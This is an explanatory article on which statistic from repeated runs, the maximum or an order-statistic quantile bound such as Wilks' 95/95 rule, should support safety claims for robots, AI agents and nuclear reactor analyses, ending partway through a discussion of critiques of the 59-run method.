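# Maximum or quantile: which statistic from repeated runs a safety claim should report

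## Repeated runs and the claims made from them

Many engineered systems give a different result each time someone runs them. A robot arm starts from a slightly different position, a language model picks its next word partly at random, and a reactor accident unfolds from a plant state that nobody knows in advance. To claim that such a system is safe, an analyst runs it several times and condenses the results, usually into one number. That number may be the maximum, which is the worst result observed, or a quantile, which is a value that a chosen share of runs stays at or below. The analyst finds a quantile by sorting the results and picking one by rank. Statisticians worked out the theory behind both in the 1940s. Reactor engineers later based licensing analyses on it, and people who test robots and AI models now use it too.

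Suppose an engineer has a robot arm move a drinking glass from one table to another ten times and records the hardest squeeze of each trial, in newtons: 17, 22, 14, 41, 16, 12, 25, 18, 20, 15. She can report that the worst run reached 41, that nine runs in ten stayed at or below 25, or that the average was 20. All three statements are correct, but they differ in how much they depend on the one bad trial. If the arm had squeezed with 400 newtons in that trial instead of 41, the maximum would be 400 and the average would be 55.9, but nine runs in ten would still be at or below 25.

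### Terms and notation

Each of n runs produces a loss, a number for which higher is worse. Subtracting a success score, such as accuracy, from the best possible score turns it into a loss. Sorting the losses from best to worst gives a list from X(1) to X(n). Each entry X(k) is an order statistic, and k is its rank.

| Term | Meaning | In the ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum across runs, X(n) | the worst cost observed | 41 |
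| Order statistic, X(k) | the k-th smallest cost | X(9) = 25 |
| Empirical quantile | the value that a proportion p of the observed runs stays at or below | 25, for p = 0.9 |
| p-quantile | the cost that a proportion p of all possible runs stays at or below | unknown |
| Bar | the cost above which a run counts as failed | 30, if the glass may crack beyond that |
| Failed runs, f | the number of observed runs above the bar | 1 |
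| Failure probability | the chance that a new run exceeds the bar | unknown |

A safety claim concerns the two unknown entries, and they are closely tied. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, use the fact that the p-quantile lies at or below the bar exactly when a run stays at or below the bar with probability at least p. "The 0.95-quantile is no higher than 30 newtons" and "at most one run in twenty exceeds 30 newtons" are therefore the same claim. (They call the quantile "value at risk", its name in finance.)

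Whoever chooses the bar should do so before seeing any results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a 2026 proposal for testing AI agents in finance, calls for setting minimum acceptable results before the runs. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, also fix the bar in advance, because a bar chosen afterwards can be fitted to the data. For example, an engineer who has already seen the ten squeezes could choose a bar of 42 to suit them.

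### What counts as a run

The ten squeezes came from one arm under one control program. If the engineer had instead trained ten control programs from scratch and tested each of them once, she might have got the same ten numbers, but they would have been evidence about the training procedure rather than about a single program.

In the first case a run is a trial of a fixed system. Vincent and colleagues keep the robot's policy, the rule that turns its situation into actions, the same in every run, and the cost varies because the circumstances do. In their first set of experiments, the simulated physics is deterministic and all the variation comes from a random starting state. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step, have more sources of variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates randomness in the model's word choice and in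 its environment from ambiguous instructions and from changes of plan between attempts. The resulting variation can be large. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once in repeated runs passed every time.

In the second case a run is a training run. Choi and colleagues define a recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw: base model, data, procedure, software, and the policy on which random elements may vary. One run executes the recipe with a fresh seed, the number that starts the random generator, and yields one trained model. However many times its publisher tests that model, n is still 1 for any claim about what the next person to follow the recipe will get. For systems that learn by trial and error, *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues,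 2019) had already used separate measures for variation across training runs and across repeated trials of one trained policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) makes the same distinction.

Repeated runs have a third meaning in reactor safety. Analysts might simulate a broken coolant pipe 59 times, each time with different values for unknowns such as the state of the plant and the nature of the break. The legal standard is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, which caps the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel at 2200 °F and requires "a high level of probability" that the calculation, including its uncertainties, stays within the limits.

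Each kind of run belongs to a population, the set of all runs that could have occurred, and a claim applies only to that population. Shockling (2015), in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, gives the example of an analyst who wants to cover accidents that happen in January and should therefore vary the containment temperature only within the range January allows. The conclusion then applies only to January accidents as the computer model predicts them, which is why analysts add deliberate pessimism to the model. Claims about training recipes are limited in a similar way. Choi and colleagues treat the same training procedure on a customer's own data as a new recipe, which the published claim does not cover.

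### Describing past runs and vouching for future ones

"Nine runs in ten stayed at or below 25" can be read in two ways. It may describe the ten runs the engineer made, which she can check by counting. Or it may be a prediction that nine in ten of all the arm's future runs will stay at or below 25, which can be false even if her count is correct. Most problems with repeated runs come from confusing these two readings.

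The figure of 25 is an estimate, and a promise based on it leaves no margin for chance. With ten runs, such an estimate is usually too low, which is the dangerous direction. If the engineer repeated the whole set of ten many times, the ninth-smallest cost would fall below the true 0.9-quantile in about 74% of the sets, for any continuous distribution of costs. This happens whenever at least nine of the ten runs land below the quantile.

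Descriptive statistics are acceptable if they are labeled as such. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on operations research problems, reports standard deviations from three repeated runs and presents them as descriptive estimates, not as confidence intervals. These show how much the three runs differed. A safety claim has to cover future runs as well, which requires an inference from the descriptive statistics.

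A claim about future runs can concern the worst case, a quantile or the average. A strict worst-case claim is that no run will ever exceed some cost. Repeated runs cannot establish this. Choi and colleagues make the same point about training, where no number of runs can show that a recipe never fails. A strict worst-case claim needs an argument from how the system works, for example that a motor is too weak to squeeze harder than 50 newtons. A quantile claim bounds the cost of all but a stated share of runs. An average-case claim concerns the mean cost over all possible runs. Vincent and colleagues show that it requires more than a quantile claim does, because any bound on the mean from a finite set of runs depends on outside knowledge about how large costs can get. Without that knowledge, a very rare and very large cost could push the true mean past the bound. A quantile does not depend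 on how far the worst runs lie beyond it, so bounding it requires no limit on costs.

### Proportion and confidence

A guarantee drawn from a random set of runs can fail through bad luck, so it needs a confidence as well as a proportion. The proportion p is the share of all possible runs that the claim covers. The confidence, 1 − δ, is how often the procedure gives a valid bound when someone repeats the whole set of n runs, and δ is the error level. A 95/95 claim covers 95% of runs with 95% confidence. Statisticians call such a bound a tolerance limit. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) restates the classical construction, due to Wilks in 1941, with the two percentages as separate settings. The construction is a sorting-based quantile bound, which reports an order statistic whose rank depends on n, p and δ.

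Shockling's paper treats 2,725 simulated pipe-break accidents as the entire population, which fixes the true 0.95-quantile of peak temperature at 1771 °F. Shockling then ran 10,000 mock safety analyses, each of which drew 59 accidents at random and reported the highest peak temperature among them. About 95% of the analyses reported a figure above 1771 °F, and the other 5%, about 500 analyses, reported one that was too low.

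The proportion therefore refers to accidents, while the confidence refers to analyses. In a real application, the analyst has only one analysis and cannot tell from its 59 results whether it belongs to the unlucky 5%. The two percentages are also not interchangeable. If the analyst reports the worst run, covering 95% of runs with 99% confidence takes at least 90 runs, while covering 99% of runs with 95% confidence takes at least 299.

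Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, complain that engineers misinterpret the formula behind the 95/95 claim and stress that such a claim does not rule out rare violations of the limit. Even when the bound is valid, up to one run in twenty may exceed it.

An analyst can turn the bound into a verdict by accepting the system when the bound is at or below the bar. Vincent and colleagues prove that this test has a probability of at most δ of false acceptance, which means declaring the claim established when it is false. This limits how often a bad system passes, but it doesn't determine what share of the passing systems are bad. If every system submitted is bad, every system that passes is bad too. The probability of the opposite error, rejecting a good system, depends on how conservative the bound is, meaning how far it lies above the quantile it bounds.

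All these guarantees are distribution-free, meaning that they hold whatever the shape of the cost distribution. They still assume that every run draws its cost independently from the same distribution, which is also the distribution of later use. Vincent and colleagues state this as two conditions, that runs have no memory or drift and that the simulator matches reality exactly, and they concede that neither ever holds perfectly. In the glass example, the assumption would fail if a gripper pad wore down from trial to trial, or if an engineer dropped the trial that reached 41 without saying so. To prevent both problems, Choi and colleagues require a fresh seed and no shared state for each run, settings fixed beforehand, and a count that includes the runs a publisher would rather discard. If runs depend on one another, the stated confidence may be wrong.

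### Why the tail and not the mean

The mean is the right summary when losses add up across runs. Wear on the gripper does, so a thousand runs cause about a thousand times the average wear. Most harm is different because safe runs don't undo it. If the gripper breaks a glass on the tenth squeeze, nine gentle squeezes don't make up for it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score on these grounds. It calls violations a "tail phenomenon", meaning that they lie at the bad end of the distribution, and gives the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. In robotics, *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) bounds the whole distribution of a policy's performance for a similar reason, since a policy with a high average reward can still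 have a long tail of low rewards.

Choi and colleagues show how badly a mean can mislead. One of their recipes trains a language model, RoBERTa-large, to detect made-up answers. If the cost is one minus the balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes), the mean over 59 training runs is 0.116, well under the bar of 0.30. Yet 12 of the 59 runs fail, and several of those produce a model hardly better than guessing. Most of the other runs have a cost near 0.03, and almost no run lands near the mean. Across 36 recipes, 27 had a mean that met the bar, but 15 of those 27 failed in more than one run in ten. Extra runs would have made the estimate of each mean more precise, but no more informative about failures.

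Reporting the spread alongside the mean may not show how bad the worst runs are. Chan and colleagues distinguish dispersion, the width of the distribution, from risk, which is how likely and how extreme its bad outcomes are. They measure dispersion by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which for the glass is the same whether the bad trial reached 41 newtons or 400. They measure risk by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst 1 − p share of runs. With p = 0.8, CVaR is the average of the two hardest squeezes of the ten, or 33 newtons. If the bad trial had reached 400 newtons, CVaR would be 212.5, but the empirical 0.8-quantile would still be 22.

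## How sorting the runs gives a bound on a quantile

Because an empirical quantile is so often too low, an analyst who wants to make a claim about future runs has to report a value from higher up the sorted list. How much higher depends only on n, p and δ. The analyst finds it by working out how many runs are likely to fall below the true quantile, even though its value is unknown.

### Counting runs below an unknown line

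Let q be the true p-quantile, with p = 0.9 in the glass example. The engineer doesn't know q, but by definition each new trial has a 90% chance of landing at or below it. (This assumes that costs vary continuously, so that no two trials tie. Ties come up later.) Each trial is therefore like a toss of a biased coin, and the number of trials that land at or below q follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n independent tosses. Bin(n, p) stands for that random number.

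The sorted list now comes in. The value X(k) lies above q exactly when fewer than k runs landed at or below q. If eight of the ten squeezes are at or below q, for example, then X(9) and X(10) lie above it and the other eight do not. So the probability that X(k) is a valid upper bound on the quantile is

P(X(k) ≥ q) = P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k − 1).

Written out, the right-hand side is the sum, for i from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The distribution of squeezes appears nowhere in it, which is why the bound is distribution-free. For ten trials and p = 0.9, the possibilities are these:

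| Squeezes at or below q | Probability | Sorted values above q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | none |
| 9 | 38.7% | X(10) |
| 8 | 19.4% | X(9) and X(10) |
| 7 | 5.7% | X(8) to X(10) |
| 6 or fewer | 1.3% | X(7) to X(10), and possibly more |

The ninth value, 25 newtons, lies above q only in the last three rows, so an engineer who reports it as a "90% quantile" can be only about 26% confident that it is above q. The maximum, 41 newtons, lies above q in every row except the top one, so the engineer can be about 65% confident that it is above q.

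To reach a confidence of 1 − δ, the analyst picks the smallest k for which P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k − 1) is at least 1 − δ, and reports X(k). A higher rank would also give a valid bound, but one more pessimistic than necessary, and a lower rank would not guarantee the required confidence. Vincent and colleagues state this rule as a theorem about the cost of a robot's policy and conclude that no other bound that always reports the same rank can improve on it.

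Because ranks are whole numbers, the confidence is usually somewhat above 1 − δ. For continuous costs, the excess is at most the probability that exactly k − 1 runs have costs at or below q. Choosing at random between two neighboring ranks can remove the excess. Vincent and colleagues trace this method to a 2005 paper by Ryszard and Wojciech Zieliński, but they use the simpler rule. With a randomized rank, two analysts with identical data could report different bounds, which is awkward for a safety claim.

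### The fewest runs that can support a claim

With ten squeezes and p = 0.9, no rank reaches 95% confidence. The maximum has the highest rank there is, and it fails as a bound whenever all n runs land at or below q, which happens with probability pⁿ. No order statistic can therefore give more confidence than 1 − pⁿ. For a claim to be possible at all, pⁿ must be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms gives n ln p ≤ ln δ, and dividing by ln p, which is negative, turns the inequality around:

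n ≥ ln δ / ln p, rounded up to a whole number.

| Proportion covered | Confidence | ln δ / ln p | Fewest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 21.9 | 22 |
| 90% | 95% | 28.4 | 29 |
| 95% | 95% | 58.4 | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 298.1 | 299 |
| 99% | 99% | 458.2 | 459 |

The third row gives the 59 simulated accidents used in reactor licensing. With 58 runs the maximum has a confidence of 94.9%, just short of the 95% target, and with 59 it has 95.2%. Halving 1 − p, the share of runs the claim leaves uncovered, roughly doubles the number of runs needed, because ln p is close to −(1 − p) when p is near 1. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% multiplies the number by only about 1.5.

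Engineers call this Wilks' formula, after Samuel Wilks's 1941 construction. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2018) reports that the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to nuclear engineering at the start of the 1990s. The paper also gives the version for any rank, which is the binomial sum above. (The paper's final condition mistakenly has one minus the probability in place of the probability, but its worked examples use the correct version.) In robotics, Vincent and colleagues reach the same rule with a proof adapted from conformal prediction, a method for putting guaranteed ranges around a model's predictions. They date the rule to a 1945 paper by Henry Scheffé and John Tukey, and remark that many practitioners seem not to know of the bound.

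An analyst who cannot make more runs can instead fix n and the confidence level and solve the formula for the proportion. Blatman and colleagues do this to bound radioactive cesium contamination in a large stock of nuclear waste, using 21 pieces chosen at random. The highest reading is 156.67 becquerels per square centimeter. With n = 21 and 95% confidence, the formula gives p = 0.867, so they can be 95% confident that at least 86.7% of the stock lies at or below that reading.

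### Why the 95th of 100 values is not a 95% bound

Ten runs are few, and one might expect the trouble with the empirical quantile to disappear as runs accumulate. It doesn't. Suppose the engineer makes 100 squeezes and wants to bound the 0.95-quantile. The confidence that each of the top values gives her is as follows:

| Value reported | Confidence that it bounds the 0.95-quantile |
|---|---|
| X(95), the empirical quantile | 38.4% |
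| X(96) | 56.4% |
| X(97) | 74.2% |
| X(98) | 88.2% |
| X(99), the second-largest | 96.3% |
| X(100), the maximum | 99.4% |

A 95/95 claim from 100 runs therefore uses the second-largest value. Most software would report the 95th-smallest value, or an interpolation near it, as the 95th percentile, but that value is more likely than not to be below the true 95th percentile.

With 1,000 runs, the 950th value bounds the 95% quantile with about 46% confidence, and the confidence at the corresponding rank approaches 50% as n grows. An empirical quantile estimates the true one, so it falls below it about half the time however many runs there are. Extra runs make the errors smaller. Blatman and colleagues describe the estimate as very imprecise below about 100 observations, particularly for quantiles near either end of the distribution. For 95% confidence from 1,000 runs, the analyst has to use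 the 962nd value.

### Counting failures gives the same test

If the engineer only needs to check the force against a bar, she can count failed runs instead of sorting and reach the same verdict. Suppose the bar is 30 newtons and she makes 100 squeezes for a 95/95 claim. Under the sorting rule, she accepts the arm if X(99) is at or below 30 newtons. This happens exactly when f, the number of squeezes above 30 newtons, is 0 or 1.

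In 1934, Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a standard method for calculating a bound on the failure probability from f. Their upper bound is the largest failure probability at which the chance of seeing f or fewer failures is at least δ. For 100 runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.0% after no failures, 4.7% after one and 6.2% after two. The engineer wants a failure probability of at most 5%, so she accepts the arm after no failures or one, as before.

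The agreement holds for every n, p and δ. The sorting rule picks the smallest k for which P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k − 1) ≥ 1 − δ, and the system passes if f is at most n − k. Restated in terms of failures, the system passes if

P(Bin(n, 1 − p) ≤ f) ≤ δ.

This condition means that a system that fails with probability exactly 1 − p would have at most a δ chance of doing this well or better. The Clopper–Pearson bound is at most 1 − p under exactly the same condition, because the chance of seeing so few failures falls as the failure probability rises. Vincent and colleagues point out this equivalence and note that both versions need the same minimum number of runs before they can accept anything.

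They also note that no method without a random element improves on the Clopper–Pearson bound, and that several popular alternatives, including the Wald and Wilson intervals, do not guarantee their stated confidence level. The Wald interval is the textbook "estimate plus or minus a margin". Its margin is proportional to the square root of f(n − f), so after ten runs without a failure, the estimated failure probability and its margin are both zero.

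The probability on the left of the last inequality is a p-value, the smallest error level at which the bound still meets the bar. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) prove in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* that any family of upper confidence bounds gives a p-value in this way. For the engineer's 100 squeezes and a required proportion of 0.95, the p-value is 3.7% after one failure and 11.8% after two. Reporting it shows how narrowly the arm passed or failed, which a verdict alone would not. Farzaneh and Simeone's example is a wireless network scheduler that must deliver at least 90% of packets within 10 milliseconds. They also report an order statistic, but they take its rank from a rule by Steven Howard and Aaditya Ramdas instead of the binomial rule.

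A failure count needs only a pass or a fail from each run, but the resulting claim applies to only one threshold. Sorting the runs requires the measured value from each, and gives a bound that readers can use with any threshold. If X(99) is 28 newtons, a reader whose glasses crack at 29 newtons and a reader whose glasses crack at 35 can both rely on it, even if the engineer had neither glass in mind. She fixed the proportion and the rank before she saw the results, so whether the bound is valid does not depend on which glass a reader has.

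The equivalence also answers a complaint that Blatman and colleagues make about Wilks' formula. They want to know what share of the waste exceeds 100 becquerels per square centimeter, and the two highest of their 21 readings are 156.67 and 79.67. They say the formula's major drawback is that it applies only at values in the sample, so they can't use it for 100. They instead use three inequalities based on the mean and standard deviation, with resampling to allow for the small sample. These put the share above 100 at no more than 44.8%, 26.5% and 23.3%, and the two lower bounds depend on assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

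Counting failures directly bounds the probability of exceeding 100. One of the 21 objects exceeds 100, so the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for f = 1 and n = 21 is 20.7% at 95% confidence. This is lower than all three of their figures and requires no resampling or assumption about the distribution's shape. Wilks' formula gives the same bound at 79.67 because the same single object lies above both values.

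### When runs tie

Many costs are whole numbers, such as the number of collisions in a run, or 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Several runs can then have the same cost, and the first step of the derivation above fails. For example, suppose a robot arm drops the glass in 3% of trials, and the cost is 1 for a drop and 0 otherwise. The 0.95-quantile of the cost is 0, but each trial has a 97% chance of a cost at or below 0, so the number of such trials follows Bin(n, 0.97) instead of Bin(n, 0.95).

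Vincent and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the runs that land strictly below q. The value X(k) is at or above q exactly when fewer than k runs are strictly below it. By definition q is the smallest cost that at least a proportion p of runs stays at or below, so the chance of landing strictly below q cannot exceed p. With a smaller chance per run, a low count becomes more likely, and

P(X(k) ≥ q) ≥ P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k − 1).

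Ties can therefore raise the confidence but never lower it. For the arm that drops glasses, no trial can cost less than 0, so every order statistic is certain to be a valid bound. An analyst with tied results keeps repeated values as separate entries in the sorted list and uses the same rank as before.

### A looser route to the same quantile

Some authors derive quantile bounds from a different result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality of 1956. It concerns the whole distribution at once. For any cost x, one can compare the share of observed runs at or below x with the true share. The inequality guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that the observed share exceeds the true one by no more than

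ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

at every x simultaneously, provided δ is at most one half. To bound the p-quantile, the analyst adds this margin to the proportion and takes the value with rank n(p + ε), rounded up. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, prove that the result is a valid bound.

The method also needs many more runs. For 100 runs and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.122, so a bound on the 0.95-quantile would require the 108th smallest value, when there are only 100. The method gives no bound until p + ε drops to 1, which takes 600 runs instead of 59 for a 95/95 claim, and 23,026 instead of 459 for a 99/99 claim.

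The inequality gives a wider margin than necessary for two reasons. First, the margin has to hold for every quantile at once, even when an analyst needs only one. Second, it is the same width everywhere, although the observed share varies much less near the ends of the distribution than in the middle. With 100 runs, the share that lands at or below the median has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 for the 0.95-quantile. A margin wide enough for the median is therefore far too wide for the tail quantiles used in safety claims.

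Snell and colleagues measured the difference on a computer-vision task. A neural network scores each of 80 kinds of object on whether it appears in a photograph, and the kinds that score above a threshold are listed. The loss ranges from 0 to 1 and combines objects missed with objects wrongly listed. In each of 1,000 random splits of the data, they used 500 photographs to bound the 0.9-quantile of the loss at each of 500 thresholds and to choose a threshold. To keep all 500 bounds valid at once, they divided δ = 0.05 by 500.

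At those settings, the binomial rule picks the 474th of the 500 sorted costs, and the DKW rule picks the 498th. The average bound was 0.166 with the binomial rule and 0.287 with DKW. On fresh photographs, the 0.9-quantile of the cost was 0.132 and 0.150 respectively. These quantiles differ because the thresholds were chosen separately for each method. Both bounds were valid, but an engineer who set a limit of 0.2 would have accepted the network using the binomial bound and rejected it using the DKW bound.

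A bound on the whole distribution is still the right tool for someone who needs many quantiles or wants to choose the proportion after seeing the data. Vincent and colleagues use the DKW inequality for their bound on CVaR, which averages over a range of quantiles. A bound based on the Berk–Jones statistic, which Snell and colleagues also tried, may be a better choice. It covers all quantiles at once, and its margin narrows toward the ends of the distribution. Its average bound on the same task was 0.179, not far above the 0.166 of the rule that covers only one quantile.

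### A check on simulated robots

The bound is proved, but an experiment can still catch a mistake in the proof or the code. Vincent and colleagues ran one on Half Cheetah, a two-legged running robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The policy was a fixed sequence of 20 actions, and the cost was lower when the robot ran forward faster and used less effort. They first simulated 10,000 rollouts, each a single execution of the policy, and took the 0.7-quantile of their costs as the true value. Then they computed the bound for p = 0.7 and δ = 0.2 from each of 1,000 fresh batches of 100 rollouts.

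For these settings, the bound is the 75th of the 100 sorted costs. The theorem guarantees that at least 80% of such bounds will hold, and the binomial formula predicts about 84%. When the experiment's 1,000 bounds were sorted from lowest to highest, the value a fifth of the way up was above the true quantile, so at least 80% of the bounds held. Some of the others fell below it, as δ = 0.2 allows. The paper plots the result without giving an exact percentage, so the experiment confirms the 80% guarantee but not the predicted 84%.

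They also compared their bound with others from the robotics and statistics literature on the same task, including the maximum, which is the special case k = n. All the bounds met the required confidence, and the binomial rule's was closest to the true quantile. The one-sided DKW rule described above would pick the 79th value here, which gives about 97% confidence when the analyst asked for 80%.

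A further experiment tested the verdicts rather than the bounds. It used Ant, a four-legged robot, and required its body to stay within a set range of heights in at least 70% of runs. Twenty policies were generated by choosing actions at random, and only some of them met the requirement. Each policy was run ten times and judged by the failure-count test with δ = 0.2, and this procedure was repeated 1,000 times. With ten runs, the test accepts a policy if it fails at most once. No policy that missed the requirement passed in more than 20% of the repetitions. The acceptance rates closely matched the binomial predictions, under which a policy that succeeds in exactly 70% of runs passes about 15% of the time.

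Both experiments satisfy the theorem's assumptions by construction, because the batches and the "true" values come from the same simulator. Vincent and colleagues derive separate corrections for when a real robot behaves differently from its simulation and for when an engineer picks the best of several policies by comparing their bounds.

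## What the maximum across runs guarantees

The hardest of the ten squeezes, 41 newtons, is an upper bound on the true p-quantile of the robot arm's squeeze force, with confidence 1 − pⁿ, where n is the number of squeezes. It may not be the limit of what the arm can do, because an eleventh squeeze could be harder.

Anyone who reports a maximum therefore makes a quantile claim, even without having chosen a proportion. Setting pⁿ equal to the error level δ gives the proportion that the maximum implies:

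p = δ^(1/n).

For ten squeezes and 95% confidence, this is 0.741. The engineer can claim that at least 74% of the arm's squeezes stay at or below 41 newtons, which is a much weaker claim than "the worst case is 41 newtons".

The same maximum also supports other claims, because a higher proportion can be had for a lower confidence. With 59 runs, the pairs include these:

| Proportion covered | Confidence |
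|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 95.2% |
| 98% | 69.6% |
| 99% | 44.7% |

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, object that reactor analysts accept the 95/95 pair without mentioning that infinitely many others are equally valid. This is a weak objection to the method, since n alone fixes all the pairs before anyone sees a result. But it is a fair warning to readers, who may not realize that a 95/95 claim from 59 runs gives less than 50% confidence that the maximum bounds 99% of runs.

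They also give an example of how much a maximum can miss. An imaginary device has 2,500 equally likely states, of which 25 break a safety limit, one of them far more severely than the rest. They ran 100 analyses of 59 random runs each. In 55 analyses the maximum was zero, meaning no run broke the limit, and only 5 analyses found the worst state. With 458 runs per analysis, all but one found a violation, but only 27 found the worst state.

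A 95/95 claim about the device is true, because the device stays within its limit in 99% of its states. Pál and Makai describe the 55 analyses as falsely concluding that the device is safe, but any that made only a 95/95 claim would have been correct. An analyst who wants to rule out a fault in 1% of states has to set the proportion at 99%, which takes at least 299 runs.

### How often later runs exceed it

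If the results of n + 1 runs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each run is equally likely to produce the highest value. The last run therefore exceeds the maximum of the first n with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 9.1% after ten runs.

The same symmetry covers any number of later runs. If the arm makes m more squeezes, the hardest of all n + m is equally likely to be any of them, and it is one of the new ones with probability

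m/(n + m).

Ties between runs can only lower these probabilities. A system that earns a 95/95 claim with 59 test runs has a 1,000/1,059 chance, or about 94%, of doing something in its next 1,000 uses that is worse than anything its developer reported. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 test runs for every later use, or 19,000 in this case.

This is consistent with the quantile bound, which allows up to 50 exceedances per thousand uses on average. The expected number here is 1,000/60, or about 17.

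The 1/(n + 1) probability is an average over all the test sets the engineer might have drawn. If her tests happened to include an unusually hard squeeze, later squeezes will rarely exceed it, but if they were all gentle, later squeezes will often exceed their maximum. She therefore cannot treat 1,000 uses as 1,000 independent chances of 1 in 60, because that would make an exceedance practically certain. The remaining 6% chance of no exceedance comes from test sets whose maximum was high enough to cover 1,000 uses.

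### Why more testing gives a worse number

A maximum can stay the same or rise as runs accumulate, but it can never fall. Pál and Makai's simulations use a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high costs, and its true 0.95-quantile is 27.7. For that one unchanging system, the typical maximum depends heavily on the number of runs:

| Runs, n | Median of the maximum | Proportion covered with 95% confidence | Chance that the next run exceeds it |
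|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 74.1% | 9.1% |
| 59 | 38 | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 50 | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

A maximum of 26 from ten runs and one of 60 from a thousand may therefore come from the same system. If two developers have identical systems and one makes 10 runs while the other makes 90, the developer that tested more carefully, with 90 runs, will report the higher maximum 90% of the time. A customer who buys the system with the lowest maximum is therefore mostly rewarding developers for testing less.

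A rule that no test run may exceed a set bar gives developers a reason to test less, unless someone fixes the number of runs, n. If a system exceeds the bar in 2% of runs, it passes with probability 82% when the developer makes 10 runs, 30% with 59 runs and 0.2% with 300 runs.

An evaluator can remove this incentive by setting the same n for everyone in advance, or by letting developers with more runs report a lower-ranked value. Either way, a maximum means little unless the report also gives n, the count of every run made, and the proportion and confidence that n implies. A usable report would read, "The hardest of ten squeezes was 41 newtons, so we can be 95% confident that at least 74% of squeezes are at or below 41 newtons."

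### Certifying robots by their worst run

Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, build a certification method on the sample maximum. The scenario approach comes from optimization, where a problem may have more constraints than anyone can check. The analyst draws n constraints at random and solves the problem for those alone. A theorem by Campi and Garatti then limits the chance that the solution violates too many of the constraints left out. If the solution consists of d adjustable numbers, the probability that it violates more than a share 1 − p of all constraints is at most

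Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

Akella and his co-authors look for a single number, the smallest that no sampled cost exceeds, which is the maximum of the sample. With d = 1 the sum reduces to pⁿ, so they derive Wilks' formula in a different way and without citing Wilks.

One test of the method used simulations of the Robotarium, a testbed for small wheeled robots. Three robots had 30 seconds to get within 10 centimeters of their goals while staying at least 15 centimeters apart. Starting positions and goals were random, and a cost above zero meant failure. For a proportion of 97.25% and an error level of one in a million, the formula requires 496 runs. The worst cost in the 500 runs performed was −0.0103, just below the failure threshold. Of 20,000 new runs, 0.13% had a higher cost than that, far below the 2.75% the claim allows.

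Akella and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure 50 times. The bound was valid every time, and the largest share of fresh runs above it was 1.14%. With six robots instead of three, 500 runs were again enough, because the formula doesn't depend on how complicated the system is.

They conclude that the method is "repeatable and reliable". But the worst cost in one of the 50 repetitions was 2.26, far above the bar, so an engineer with only that set of runs could not have certified the robots. If 0.13% is close to the true share above −0.0103, up to 48% of 500-run sets would contain a failure. Whether the method is repeatable depends on whether "repeatable" refers to the bound's validity or to its value, an ambiguity nuclear engineers have been arguing about for two decades.

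### Fifty-nine simulated accidents

Reactor analysts once relied on deliberately pessimistic calculations. In the early 1980s, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its commissioners that they planned to let companies relax some of that pessimism if they could justify it with statistical uncertainty analysis. A 1989 regulatory guide proposed that a 95% probability would satisfy the legal requirement of "a high level of probability". Shockling explains that in American practice this came to mean 95% probability with 95% confidence.

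In the simplest version of the method, the analyst simulates 59 pipe breaks, takes the highest peak cladding temperature (cladding is the tubing around the fuel) as the 95/95 bound, and compares it with the legal limit. Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues (2014) describe order statistics as the most common way to meet the 95/95 standard.

Shockling traces the spread of the method to a general framework that Guba, Makai and Pál published in 2003. Pál and Makai then became the method's best-known critics. In *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (2002), they had recommended bounds of this kind, alongside a second method called the sign test. By 2005, they were writing that the 95/95 method "simply fails" for some asymmetric distributions.

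### The objection that the maximum doesn't repeat

Pál and Makai object that an analyst who repeats the 59 runs gets a higher maximum half the time. Both maxima come from the same distribution, so by symmetry each is equally likely to be the higher one. The formula m/(n + m) also gives one half when m = n. Pál and Makai imagine a regulator who independently checks a company's analysis and finds a smaller safety margin in 50% of cases, which embarrasses the analyst.

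To show the size of the effect, they drew 1,000 sets of 59 runs from the lognormal distribution described above. The maxima ranged from 22 to 132. In an earlier demonstration, Pál and Makai analyzed the same distribution four times with 100 runs each and got maxima of 33, 38, 36 and 53. With a limit of 40, an analyst would have called the system safe after any of the first three analyses but not after the fourth.

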